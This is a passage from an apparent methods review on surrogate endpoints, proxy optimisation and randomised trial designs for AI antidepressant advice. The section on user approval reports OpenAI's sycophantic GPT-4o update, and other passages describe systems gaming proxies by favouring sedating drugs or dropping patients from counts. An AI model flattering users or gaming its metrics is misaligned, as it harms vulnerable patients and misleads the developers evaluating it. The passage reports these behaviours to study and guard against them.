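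The best-known of those definitions comes from the statistician Ross Prentice. As Molenberghs (2023), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, quotes it, testing whether a treatment affects the proxy should be equivalent to testing whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition behind this, known as the Prentice criterion, is

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

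where Y is the outcome, S the proxy, X the patient's baseline data and W the treatment. Once we know how a patient did on the proxy, knowing which treatment she took should tell us nothing more about her outcome. The example fails this test, because an early improver has a 70% chance of remission on one drug and 50% on the other.

Analysts can check the criterion only in a study that measured the treatment, the proxy and the final outcome in the same patients, which means waiting for the final outcome at least once. A small study may miss a real violation. With 40 early improvers on one drug and 60 on the other, a gap of 20 percentage points between their final outcome rates would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

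*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a proxy is likely to mislead. One is whether the treatment might harm the true outcome in a way that bypasses the proxy, as weight gain does here. Another is whether the proxy and the outcome are correlated only because they share a cause. For example, people whose depression began recently may both improve within two weeks and recover by six months. Improving everyone's sleep in the first two weeks would not change how long they had been ill, so it might not help them recover.

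VanderWeele also asks whether the people whose proxy changes with treatment are different from those in whom the proxy affects the final outcome. Early relief might help patients who would otherwise give up on treatment, while a sedating drug mostly brings early relief to patients with insomnia who would have persisted anyway. In depression, the answer to all three questions is at least "possibly", so a good week-two result is weak evidence about remission when the drugs have different side effects.

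### The heart-rhythm drugs

In the 1980s, cardiologists learned through patients' deaths that a treatment can improve a convenient outcome without improving the one that matters. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saves lives.

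Investigators first gave patients a drug and checked their heart rhythm on a portable monitor. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and the extra beats had subsided in 1,727 of them. Only these patients, who already counted as successes by the proxy, were then randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs but could not explain the extra deaths.

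*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as its main example of the surrogate paradox. The evidence is unusually clear because the trial was randomised and nobody can misjudge whether a patient has died. Without a placebo group, a doctor would have seen steady heart rhythms and more than nine in ten patients alive after ten months, and could easily have blamed the deaths on heart disease.

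Medicine has since had milder disappointments with proxies. Kaul and Khurshid point out that randomised trials found screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer to be less worthwhile than expected. They see a similar risk with AI that looks for polyps during a colonoscopy. Some polyps grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and removing them has its own risks, so finding as many as possible isn't ideal.

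### Combining several early measures

One early measure may miss much of what a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two datasets. Past records show early measures and final outcomes, and a new experiment shows treatments and early measures but has not run long enough to show final outcomes. The analyst uses the records to predict the final outcome from the early measures:

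index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here S can include many measures, such as sleep, mood, side effects and missed doses at week four. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment, and the estimated long-term effect is

average index with the new treatment − average index without it

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data. They used one site, Riverside, as the new experiment and three other sites as the past records. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than when using the nine-year data. The estimate is more precise because it ignores later ups and downs that are assumed to have nothing to do with the programme.

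The estimate is valid if the experiment assigned treatment fairly, the early measures together meet the Prentice criterion, and a given set of early results predicts the same final outcome in the experiment as in the records. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability. They prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

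The assumptions fail for the sedating drug, and the index gets the direction of its effect wrong. If the records come from patients on the usual drug, the index is 70% for early improvers and 30% for everyone else. For the sedating drug, it then predicts 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% remission, an eight-point gain, when the drug really lowers remission by eight points. The interval around this wrong estimate would also be about two and a half times narrower than one based on actual remissions, because the index varies less between patients than remission does.

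Athey and colleagues give an advertising example that resembles the situation of a new AI policy. Clicks predict purchases when adverts are informative, so an index built on those adverts gives weight to clicks. If the new treatment is a clickbait advert, it raises clicks without raising purchases, and the index overstates its effect. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error. In the depression example, adding weight change and missed doses might do the same.

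An AI policy can break comparability by prescribing a different mix of drugs from the one clinicians chose in the records. A five-point improvement at week four may then no longer predict remission as it did in those records. The policy can also break the Prentice criterion, which requires the early measure to capture the treatment's full effect on the later outcome, by continuing to give advice after that measure is taken. For example, a poor dose increase recommended in month three affects remission, but a week-four measure can't capture that effect.

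Hidden causes that affect both the early measures and the final outcome are a further problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that they make surrogate estimates too high even when the early measures capture the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome. In the records above, early improvers remit 40 percentage points more often than other patients. If half of that gap exists because people with a good prognosis also tend to improve early, a drug that raises the early improvement rate by 20 points raises remission by four points, rather than the eight estimated from the full gap. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a method meant to correct for such causes, but any such correction needs its own assumptions.

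Online platforms have more experience with these methods than medicine does, because the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most of them thought short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months.

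This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject all proxies because of CAST. But the experts were mostly talking about predicting a measure from an early reading of it, which they found hard to beat. This gives some support to using an early PHQ-9 score to predict a later one, but much less to using refills to predict whether someone can work.

The exceptions also resemble the changes an AI adviser might make. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. The time they spent on the site fell at first but was higher than the control group's after a year.

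### Early improvement as a reason to change drugs

Improvement at two weeks is the most thoroughly studied proxy in depression treatment. *Rationale and design of the randomised clinical trial comparing early medication change* notes that guidelines allowed three to eight weeks before changing an ineffective drug, but analyses of past trials suggested that improvement usually begins within 10 to 14 days. Patients whose HAM-D score had fallen by less than 20% after two weeks seldom did well later. Identifying these patients early could spare them weeks on the wrong drug.

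Early improvement predicts later response, but imprecisely. *Predicting antidepressant response by monitoring early improvement of individual symptoms of depression* used individual data from 30 trials, in which 6,058 patients took antidepressants. Improvement in the total depression score by week two predicted response at week six with an AUC of 0.73. Of the patients predicted not to respond, 29% had responded by week six and 43% by week twelve, compared with 51% and 69% of all patients. Stopping a drug at week two in patients predicted not to respond would therefore take it away from many who would have responded.

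Early results forecast remission better in a trial of 1,522 American veterans whose depression had not responded to at least one earlier drug. *Predictability of Nonremitting Depression After First 2 Weeks of Antidepressant Treatment* reports that 93% of those without a 20% improvement by week two were not in remission at week twelve. However, investigators had randomised the veterans to three treatments, and the forecast worked equally well for all three, so a poor start gave doctors no reason to prefer one of them.

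The early medication change (EMC) trial tested whether acting on the forecast helps. Eight German centres enrolled 889 inpatients and day-hospital patients, and 879 of them started escitalopram. After two weeks, the investigators randomised the 192 patients who had improved by less than 20%. Of these, 97 switched to venlafaxine at once, and doctors added lithium at day 28 if there was still no improvement (Dreimüller, Wagner and colleagues, 2019, *Predictors of the effectiveness of an early medication change strategy*). The other 95 stayed on escitalopram until day 28, and those who had not responded by then switched to venlafaxine. Patients and doctors knew the treatment, but the raters who scored the HAM-D didn't.

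*Randomized controlled study of early medication change for non-improvers to antidepressant therapy* (2016) reports that 24% of the early-change group and 16% of the usual-care group were in remission at eight weeks (p = 0.2056). The low rates in both groups support the forecast that these patients would do badly, but the trial did not show that changing the drug early raised remission rates.

The EMC trial also didn't show that early change is useless. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +19 percentage points, and most secondary outcomes favoured early change. A trial would need about 390 patients per group, four times as many as EMC had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points. The usual-care patients who did not respond also got venlafaxine two weeks later, so the trial compared an early switch with a slightly later one. Pooled results from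 eight randomised trials of switching versus continuing antidepressants also showed no difference.

Dreimüller and colleagues looked for patients who might benefit more from early change. They report in their abstract that among people already on medication when they entered the study, remission was 24.2% with early change and 8.6% with usual care. But according to the results section, both figures come from the usual-care group, where remission was 8.6% among patients with previous medication and 24.2% among those without. In the early-change group the pattern was reversed, with 31.2% remission among patients with previous medication and 17.1% among those without. This could be a real difference in who benefits, but the team tested a dozen characteristics, and none of the direct tests for such differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

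An AI system that recommends a new drug whenever week-two improvement is below 20% would be relying on an accurate forecast, but without good evidence that its advice helps.

### Choosing a policy by its proxy score

The EMC trial used a proxy only to identify patients who were doing badly. The heart-rhythm drugs, which were meant to suppress abnormal beats, show the danger of choosing treatments for their effect on a proxy. The danger grows when a developer uses a proxy to choose among many policies or to train an AI, because policies whose benefits are overstated by the proxy are more likely to be selected.

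Suppose a developer compares 20 policies whose true values vary with a standard deviation of one HAM-D point. The proxy misjudges each policy by an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. If both follow bell curves, the policy with the best proxy score will on average score 4.2 points above the average policy. Its expected true advantage is

4.2 × 1² / (1² + 2²) ≈ 0.8 points

With 1,000 policies to choose from, the winner's advantage grows to 7.2 points on the proxy but only 1.4 points on the true outcome. Adding patients would not reduce these errors, because they come from bias in the proxy, not sampling noise.

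Under these assumptions, the search still finds a better policy than random choice would, but the improvement is much smaller than the proxy indicates. The search can do harm when whatever inflates the proxy also worsens the outcome, as sedation did in the earlier example. The HAM-D's three insomnia questions are worth up to six points in total, while the average antidepressant lowers the whole score by about two points more than placebo. An AI trained to lower the HAM-D score by week two could succeed by recommending sedating drugs for everyone who sleeps badly.

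A policy can also score well by changing which patients report their outcomes. Suppose half of an app's 100 patients improve by eight PHQ-9 points and half by two, for an average of five. If 30 of the patients who improved by only two find the app annoying and stop answering, the average among the rest rises to 6.3, and the policy would look better to the developer even though no patient is better off.

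A system may even be able to select which patients are counted in its results. If half of a clinic's patients have a 60% chance of remission and half have a 20% chance, the overall rate is 40%. If the system refers half of the 20% group to a specialist, the rate among the remaining patients rises to 47%. Referring them may be good care, but the seven-point increase is not a treatment benefit. Prognosis similarly distorted the estimates in Rhee's stroke study.

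Refills and engagement can also rise without patients getting better. Some antidepressants cause unpleasant symptoms when patients stop taking them, so a policy trained on refills might come to favour those drugs. Sigerson and colleagues describe what one expert called metric gaming. A team might find that users who were active on day 7 of past experiments tended to be active on day 60 as well, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up but would no longer predict activity on day 60. A mental health app could easily do the same with its daily mood check.

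Optimising the outcome measure carries a similar risk. Strobl describes several algorithms that choose which symptoms to count, including one that looks for the score on which treatments differ most. If one treatment is sedating, that score may consist mostly of sleep items.

Some direct evidence on training with a proxy comes from business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for raising a company's revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, whereas one trained on a surrogate index did better. The choice of proxy matters, but unlike in medicine, a firm that chooses badly loses only money and can measure its outcome, revenue, exactly.

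### An AI trained on user approval

The most public case of over-optimising a proxy for good advice was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please users by validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Any of these could be dangerous for a depressed or manic person.

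OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In one update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and others had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

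The pre-release checks had much the same weakness as the training. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of users' positive signals. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

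This company's early account of its own mistake doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings or measure harm to anyone's health, but it is still a good reason to distrust satisfaction scores for mental health advice. A patient with severe depression may believe that treatment is pointless, and a chatbot that agrees could get a thumbs-up. After one conversation, patients can judge whether they felt heard, but not whether a different drug would have worked better.

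Grades from experts or other AI systems can be proxies too. In Schmidgall and colleagues' simulated psychiatric interviews, training on automated grades improved the model, but by much less than the automated score suggested.

### Safeguards

Using several outcomes makes a proxy harder to exploit. A developer might combine mood, sleep, side effects and ability to work, and report each one alongside the total so that doctors can see if only sleep has improved. Sigerson and colleagues' experts also preferred simple combinations, because people need to know why a score moved before they can trust it.

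Harms should usually have fixed limits as well as counting against a policy's total score. In a weighted total, a large enough gain on the proxy can offset any amount of harm. A limit could instead rule out any policy that causes serious weight gain in more than 20% of patients, however good its remission rate.

Limits work only if someone counts the patients who stop responding. The EMC trial counted anyone who left before day 28 as not in remission, which removes the reward for losing patients who are doing badly. A developer could do the same in training, although this would misclassify patients who leave because they have recovered.

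Delayed audits measure the outcome that the proxy stands for. A clinic could pick patients at random when they start treatment and have an independent rater interview them six months later, whether or not they still use the system. The developer must not train on the audit results, or the audit becomes another target. The audit also has to be large. In the sedating drug example, a trial with fewer than 100 patients per group would probably detect the 20-point gain in early improvement, but it would take about 600 per group to detect the eight-point loss in remission. A company that enrolled only enough patients to detect the early gain would probably miss the loss and announce a success.

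OpenAI has changed its release process along similar lines. It said that problems such as sycophancy would block a release even if user tests looked good, and that it would give more weight to testers' judgment. This makes sense for harms that testers can recognise in conversation, but testers cannot spot a drug recommendation that looks sensible and leads to poor results after three months.

The strongest support for a proxy comes from randomised trials that followed patients to the final outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that researchers have to compare trials to check whether treatments with larger effects on the proxy also have larger effects on the outcome. A correlation between the proxy and the outcome across patients in one trial can't show this.

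Even that comparison can mislead. If one group happens to contain more patients who were going to recover anyway, its results will look better at both week two and month six. Sigerson and colleagues note that randomly reshuffling the treatment labels, which removes any real effect, still leaves a strong relationship between the two sets of results. One remedy is to split each trial in half at random, then compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. The two estimates then come from different patients, but each is less precise, so the method needs many large trials.

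Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. The workshop experts generally agreed, however, that an index works well only for the kind of experiment used to validate it. Twenty trials comparing ordinary antidepressants might justify using week-four scores to compare two more, but they would not justify using those scores to judge an AI that changes doses every week, or one that its developer trained to improve them.

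## Designing randomised trials of AI advice

A randomised trial avoids hidden confounding and can follow patients to the outcome that matters. But a trial of advice is harder to design than a drug trial, because doctors may ignore the advice or may have chosen the same drug without it.

### Patients, clinicians or clinics

Investigators can randomise patients, so that each doctor sees the AI's advice for some patients and not for others. They can also randomise doctors, so that each doctor always or never sees the advice, or they can randomise whole clinics. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them medical. Of these trials, 69% randomised decision-makers, 19% randomised single decisions and 4% randomised groups of decision-makers. Three-quarters of the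 trials took place in artificial settings, such as written cases.

Randomising patients usually needs the smallest sample, but it risks contamination, in which the control group gets some of the benefit of the AI's advice. A doctor who sees the AI recommend mirtazapine for patients with insomnia may start prescribing it to control patients too. If control patients get a fifth of the benefit, the trial will measure four-fifths of the true effect and will need 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many patients to detect it.

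Showing advice for only some patients may also change how doctors use it. Wang and Baiocchi model doctors who follow an AI more readily the more often they see its advice. In a long trial, the estimated gain in correct decisions is then wrong by

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of decisions with advice, μ is the share of the AI's recommendations that are correct, and β is how much constant exposure would raise agreement with the AI. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the trial underestimates the gain by six percentage points. If doctors instead tire of wrong advice and begin to ignore it, the trial overestimates the gain. These models assume two options, one of them correct, so they give only a rough idea of what would happen with antidepressants.

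Randomising clinics prevents most contamination, but patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. With m patients per clinic, the required sample grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Detecting a two-point difference on the HAM-D takes about 250 patients per group when patients are randomised individually. With an ICC of 0.05, randomising clinics takes many more:

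| Patients per clinic | Design effect | Patients per group | Clinics per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 363 | 37 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 488 | 25 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 1,488 | 15 |

However many patients a clinic enrols, they provide no more information than 1/ICC independent patients (20 here), so the trial needs at least 13 clinics per group. The ICC is often a guess at the planning stage. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a trial that used written cases, allowed for an ICC from 0.1 to 0.4 when setting its target of 250 participants.

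With 20 patients per clinic, randomising patients is more efficient than randomising clinics until contamination reaches about 28%. But contamination makes the estimate too low, whereas clustering only makes it less precise.

Harrison, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Study protocol for the antidepressant advisor (ADeSS)*, chose to randomise general practices in South London. Their software suggests the next antidepressant for patients who have already tried at least two. They planned to recruit only one GP per practice, so that GPs with and without the software wouldn't discuss it. One aim of this small feasibility trial was to estimate the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) for a larger trial.

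Randomising clinics also creates a risk of recruitment bias, because patients usually join after their doctor knows the clinic's allocation. A doctor with a new AI tool may be keen to enrol difficult cases. If severely ill patients finish six points worse than the rest and make up 60% of the AI group but 50% of the control group, the AI group will finish 0.6 points worse on average even if the advice has no effect.

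In ADeSS, a search of medical records finds possible participants, and the research team rather than the GP decides who is eligible. Patients don't know which group their practice is in, so the allocation shouldn't affect whether they agree to take part. Analysts can also adjust for baseline severity, but not for unrecorded differences.

### What to compare the advice with

An AI package for depression might help in several ways. Suppose weekly symptom scores improve outcomes by 1.0 HAM-D point because doctors notice failing drugs sooner. Patients' hope that a computer has found the right drug for them adds 0.4 points. The AI also favours a drug that works better on average, which adds 0.5, and matching patients to drugs adds 0.3. The measured benefit then depends on the control group:

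| Control group | Benefit measured | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 2.2 points | The whole package |
| Guideline care with the same measurements | 1.2 points | Hope, better average drug, matching |
| Sham advice with the same measurements | 0.8 points | Better average drug, matching |
| Best single drug for everyone, with the same measurements and hopes | 0.3 points | Matching |

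A health service deciding whether to buy the package may reasonably compare it with usual care. But a company that claims its AI finds the right drug for each patient needs the last comparison, the only one of the four that isolates the effect of personalisation. The investigators must choose the single drug before the trial, from other data, and doctors must be free to avoid it in patients for whom it is unsafe.

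Cancer researchers have used a similar design. *Targeting targeted agents* describes a "customized strategy", in which everyone in the control group gets the same treatment and treatment in the other group depends on a biological marker. If the marker-guided group can get a new drug that the control group can't, a good drug may make a useless marker look valuable. A disappointing result is also hard to interpret. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) notes that the test may be no more accurate than the old one, doctors may use its results badly, or the treatments may not work well.

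ADeSS compares its software with treatment as usual, but patients in both groups record their symptoms weekly in an app, and GPs in both groups learn how to use the scores. The difference between the groups therefore excludes much of the benefit of measurement. Harrison and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Rollman's group with three arms: specific treatment advice, a general prompt that the patient's depression needed treatment, and usual care. Comparing the first two arms shows whether specific advice adds anything to a general prompt.

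Sham advice looks like the AI's recommendation but doesn't use the patient's data to choose between suitable drugs. In the pain experiment by Sandra and colleagues, believing that a sham treatment was personalised increased its effect. A sham could select at random from the drugs that a guideline accepts for that patient. It could also shuffle the AI's recommendations among patients who could safely take any of them. Shuffling keeps the mix of drugs the same, so it would also isolate the effect of matching drugs to patients, but shuffled advice is easier to beat than the best single drug.

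Sham advice is ethical only if experts have no good reason to prefer one of the available drugs for the patient. It would be wrong for a patient with psychotic depression, for example, if it might withhold a treatment known to work better. The software must exclude unsafe choices, and the doctor must be able to overrule it. Patients and doctors should also know beforehand that some recommendations aren't personalised, although doctors who know that half the recommendations may be random will probably follow fewer of them, including the real ones.

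### Blinding

Full blinding is rare in AI trials. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that two of 65 trials were double-blind, 24 had no blinding, and 18 gave no details about blinding.

Doctors usually know whether they have AI advice, but others in the trial can often be kept unaware. In ADeSS, the patients, the researchers who rate outcomes and the senior statistician don't know the allocation. The planned main outcome for the larger ADeSS trial is a questionnaire that patients fill in, so their expectations could bias the results if GPs revealed that they were using the software.

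A trial can blind the people who deliver treatment if the AI and the experts choose from the same options. *Comparing clinical decision-making of AI technology to a multi-professional care team* (Stephenson, Jagayat and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for such a trial in 186 people with depression. Participants would get online cognitive behavioural therapy, either alone, with weekly calls or with medication. An algorithm would choose the treatment for half of them, using the PHQ-9 score and written answers to six questions, and a team including a psychiatrist would choose for the other half. All participants would complete both the algorithm's and the team's assessments, so patients and therapists could see which treatment was chosen but not whether the algorithm or the team chose it. This design compares the AI with the team, so it can't show how much a team would improve with the AI's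 advice.

### When clinicians ignore the advice

Patients whose doctors ignore the AI should still count in the AI group, because some doctors will ignore it in ordinary practice too. Analysing only the patients whose doctors followed the advice would bring back confounding, since doctors may overrule the AI mostly for their sickest patients.

Investigators can estimate how much the advice helped where it changed a decision. Wang and Baiocchi give the formula

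effect among changed decisions = average effect / share of decisions changed

Suppose doctors choose the AI's preferred drug for 80% of patients when they see its advice and 50% when they don't. The advice then changes 30% of decisions. If the average gain across all patients is 0.3 points, the patients whose treatment changed gained an average of 1 point. To find the 50%, the investigators have to run the AI for control patients too and record its recommendations without showing them to the doctors.

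The formula assumes that advice never makes a doctor abandon a drug the AI also prefers, and that advice helps patients only by changing the decision. If patients also improve because they trust the computer, dividing by 0.3 wrongly attributes that improvement to the change of drug. The division also increases the uncertainty, so an estimate of 0.3 ± 0.2 points becomes 1.0 ± 0.7.

Recording why doctors did not follow the advice helps explain a poor result. A doctor might have disagreed with the recommendation, received it after writing the prescription or never opened the screen. ADeSS rates how many of the recommended steps each GP followed, from none to all.

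### Dilution and disagreement

The 70% of patients whose treatment doesn't change add only noise to the comparison. With a standard deviation of 8 points, a trial needs about 11,000 patients per group to detect the 0.3-point average gain.

A much smaller trial can test the same one-point gain by randomising only the patients for whom the AI and the doctor disagree. The doctor first records a choice without seeing the AI's. If both choose the same drug, the patient takes it and needs no follow-up for the trial. If the choices differ, the trial randomises the patient to the doctor's choice or the AI's.

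| | Randomise everyone | Randomise disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from AI | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| Patients screened | About 22,000 | About 6,700 |
| Patients randomised and followed up | About 22,000 | About 2,000 |

*Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) discusses this design for medical tests that guide treatment. The FOAM study, described by Hot and colleagues, uses it to compare two ways of checking whether a woman's fallopian tubes are open. The study gives all participants both tests and randomises only those with conflicting results to management based on one or the other.

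The saving in this example requires that the AI and the doctor disagree about 30% of patients, that each patient is willing and able to take either drug safely, and that patients get the drug they are assigned. If doctors refused the AI's choice half the time, the average gain would fall to half a point. The trial would then need to screen nearly 27,000 patients to find about 8,000 on whom the AI and the doctor disagree.

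The calculation also assumes that advice has no effect on patients when the AI and the doctor agree. But agreement might make a doctor more confident, or encourage a patient to keep taking the drug. A trial restricted to disagreements would miss these effects.

Doctors would know that the AI disagreed with them about every patient in the trial. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that this knowledge could affect recruitment and later treatment, and that patients with conflicting results may differ from other patients. A psychiatrist who feels strongly about a case may refuse to randomise the patient, which would leave the trial with mostly cases where the choice hardly matters. Doctors will also see the AI's choice for some patients, which could contaminate the comparison.

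Even a clear result would show only whether the AI or the doctor chooses better when they disagree. In ordinary use, doctors decide which advice to accept. If they accept the AI's good suggestions and reject its bad ones, giving them advice could help even when the AI's choices are no better than theirs on average. If they do the opposite, advice from a good AI could be useless.

Random disclosure keeps more of the normal decision process. Hot and colleagues describe a version in which every patient has two tests and doctors see the result of only one, chosen at random. In a trial of AI advice, the software could make a recommendation for every patient and keep it hidden while the doctor records an initial choice. The trial could then randomise whether the doctor sees the recommendation. Investigators would compare outcomes across all patients, then among those for whom the initial choice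 and the recommendation differed. The second comparison is still randomised because both were recorded before randomisation. However, asking for an initial choice may make doctors less willing to change their minds.

Hot and colleagues also suggest analysing each direction of disagreement separately. An AI might be right when it advises switching a drug the doctor wants to continue, but wrong when it advises continuing one the doctor wants to stop. An overall average could hide both results, but a separate analysis would need a large sample for each subgroup.

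The number of disagreements and the outcome rates are hard to predict, so the planned sample size may be wrong. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* proposes correcting it during the trial. The overall success rate combines both groups, so it doesn't reveal which is doing better.

Dilution can also make an AI look as good as experts when it isn't. Stephenson and colleagues expected similar outcomes from the algorithm and the team. If the two agree on 70% of patients, and the algorithm's choices are three PHQ-9 points worse for the rest, the average difference is 0.9 points. With 93 people per group and a standard deviation of 6, the estimate would be uncertain by about 1.7 points either way, so the harm would probably go unnoticed. Everyone in the trial already takes both assessments, so the team could record a choice for every participant, and the investigators could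 then compare outcomes where the two disagreed.

### Sequences of treatment

Depression treatment often takes several decisions, and the best second drug may depend on the first. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, randomises patients again when they reach a new decision. Suppose patients are randomised to start on either sertraline or escitalopram. After eight weeks, those who haven't responded are randomised again, either to switch drugs or to add another.

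This trial contains four simple policies, one of which is "start sertraline, and switch if there is no response". If 200 patients start sertraline and half respond, 100 responders and about 50 non-responders will have followed that policy. A responder had a 1/2 chance of doing so and a non-responder a 1/4 chance, so their importance weights are 2 and 4. If 70 of the responders and 15 of the switchers are in remission at six months, the estimated policy value is

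(70 × 2 + 15 × 4) / (100 × 2 + 50 × 4) = 50%

The investigators know these weights exactly because they set the choice probabilities. The weights are also small, so the 150 patients have an effective sample size of 133.

Like STAR\*D, the Japanese SUN☺D trial used repeated randomisation in about 2,000 people with untreated depression. It first randomised clinics to a lower or higher target dose of sertraline. After three weeks, it randomised patients who weren't in remission to continue sertraline, add mirtazapine or switch to mirtazapine.

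A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) is better suited to developing a policy than to testing one. An AI that uses 50 facts about a patient may recommend treatment sequences that few participants received, so the estimate of the policy's value would be imprecise. Once developers have settled on a policy, a two-group trial can randomise patients at the start to sequences chosen with or without the AI. The comparison then covers every later decision, so patients need not be randomised again at each one.

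### Repeated trials in the same patient

An n-of-1 trial is a repeated crossover trial in a single patient, with the order of treatments randomised. An aggregated n-of-1 trial combines the results of many such patients, which can show both the average difference between the treatments and how much that difference varies. If each patient completes k pairs of treatment periods, the variance of the average difference in n patients is

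(t² + 2σ²/k) / n

where t is the spread of true differences between patients and σ is the random variation in one patient's score from period to period. With a t of 2, a σ of 4 and three pairs, about 115 patients are enough to detect a one-point difference. An ordinary trial needs about 1,000 per group.

The saving disappears if the first treatment still affects patients during the second. Suppose drug A improves scores by four points more than drug B. If half of this advantage carries over when patients switch from A to B, the measured difference in those patients is only two points. Fluoxetine and its main breakdown product can stay in the body for weeks. A long gap between drugs removes this chemical carry-over, but it leaves sick patients untreated and doesn't help when patients have already recovered on the first drug.

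N-of-1 trials work better for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), because stimulants act within hours and wear off within about a day. An Australian service run by Jane Nikles and colleagues used N-of-1 trials to test stimulants in individual children. The design is less suited to testing whether doctors should have AI advice, because a doctor can't forget a useful recommendation when the next period begins.

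### Stepped-wedge rollouts

If a health system plans to give an AI to every clinic but cannot install it everywhere at once, a stepped-wedge trial can randomise the order in which clinics get it. During the rollout, investigators can compare clinics that have the advice with clinics still waiting. ED-SAFE 2, a suicide-prevention trial, used this design to introduce better screening and safety planning in eight American emergency departments.

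The investigators must account for calendar time. If depression outcomes improve by a point over the year because waiting times fall, a simple before-and-after comparison will attribute that point to the AI. The investigators must also account for patients who are partway through treatment when their clinic switches to the AI. If clinics switch at eight-week intervals and outcomes take eight weeks, this includes everyone who starts treatment in the eight weeks before their clinic's switch. The clinic can withhold the AI's advice from those patients, or the analysts can exclude them under a rule set in advance.

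Effects may change as clinicians get used to the advice, and only 51 of Wang and Baiocchi's 274 trials examined this. In their proposed "stepped double wedge" design, some clinicians start using the AI at staggered times, others stop at staggered times, and the rest use it always or never. This design can separate the effect of first seeing advice from the effect of growing used to it. For example, if advice adds one point at first but growing used to it removes 0.8, the lasting gain is only 0.2. Comparing clinicians who have just lost the AI with those who never had it shows whether the first group's own skills have declined.

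In simulations of growing reliance on the AI, the design needed at least 175 clinicians to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising single decisions did. That figure assumes that constant exposure raised agreement by 20 percentage points. With a 10-point rise, the design needed about 833 clinicians. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers, so few researchers could use this design without help from a large health system.

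### Factorial trials

A factorial trial tests several components at once. With two components, such as weekly symptom scores and AI drug recommendations, it randomises patients to neither, one, the other or both. With 125 patients in each group, 250 will have recommendations and 250 won't. The same 500 patients also allow a comparison of care with and without weekly scores. Two separate trials would need 1,000 patients for the same precision.

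This works well if the components act independently. If the AI adds two points with weekly scores but nothing without them, its average effect across the trial is one point. A trial of 500 patients would be too small to show reliably that the effect depends on the scores.

IMPROVE-2, a trial led by Edward Watkins, used a factorial design to test seven components of online therapy for depression. For AI systems that plan and act through several steps, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* recommends factorial or similarly matched comparisons that keep the underlying model, data, instructions and interface the same. Otherwise, a benefit attributed to better planning might come from giving the system more information.

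### Adaptive allocation

Some trials change the chance of getting each treatment as results arrive, so that more patients get whichever treatment seems to work better. This helps little when outcomes are slow. If a trial enrols 20 patients a week and measures depression at eight weeks, 160 will have joined before the first result. If a 500-patient trial enrols at the same rate but measures remission at six months, it will finish recruiting in 25 weeks, before it has any results to adapt to.

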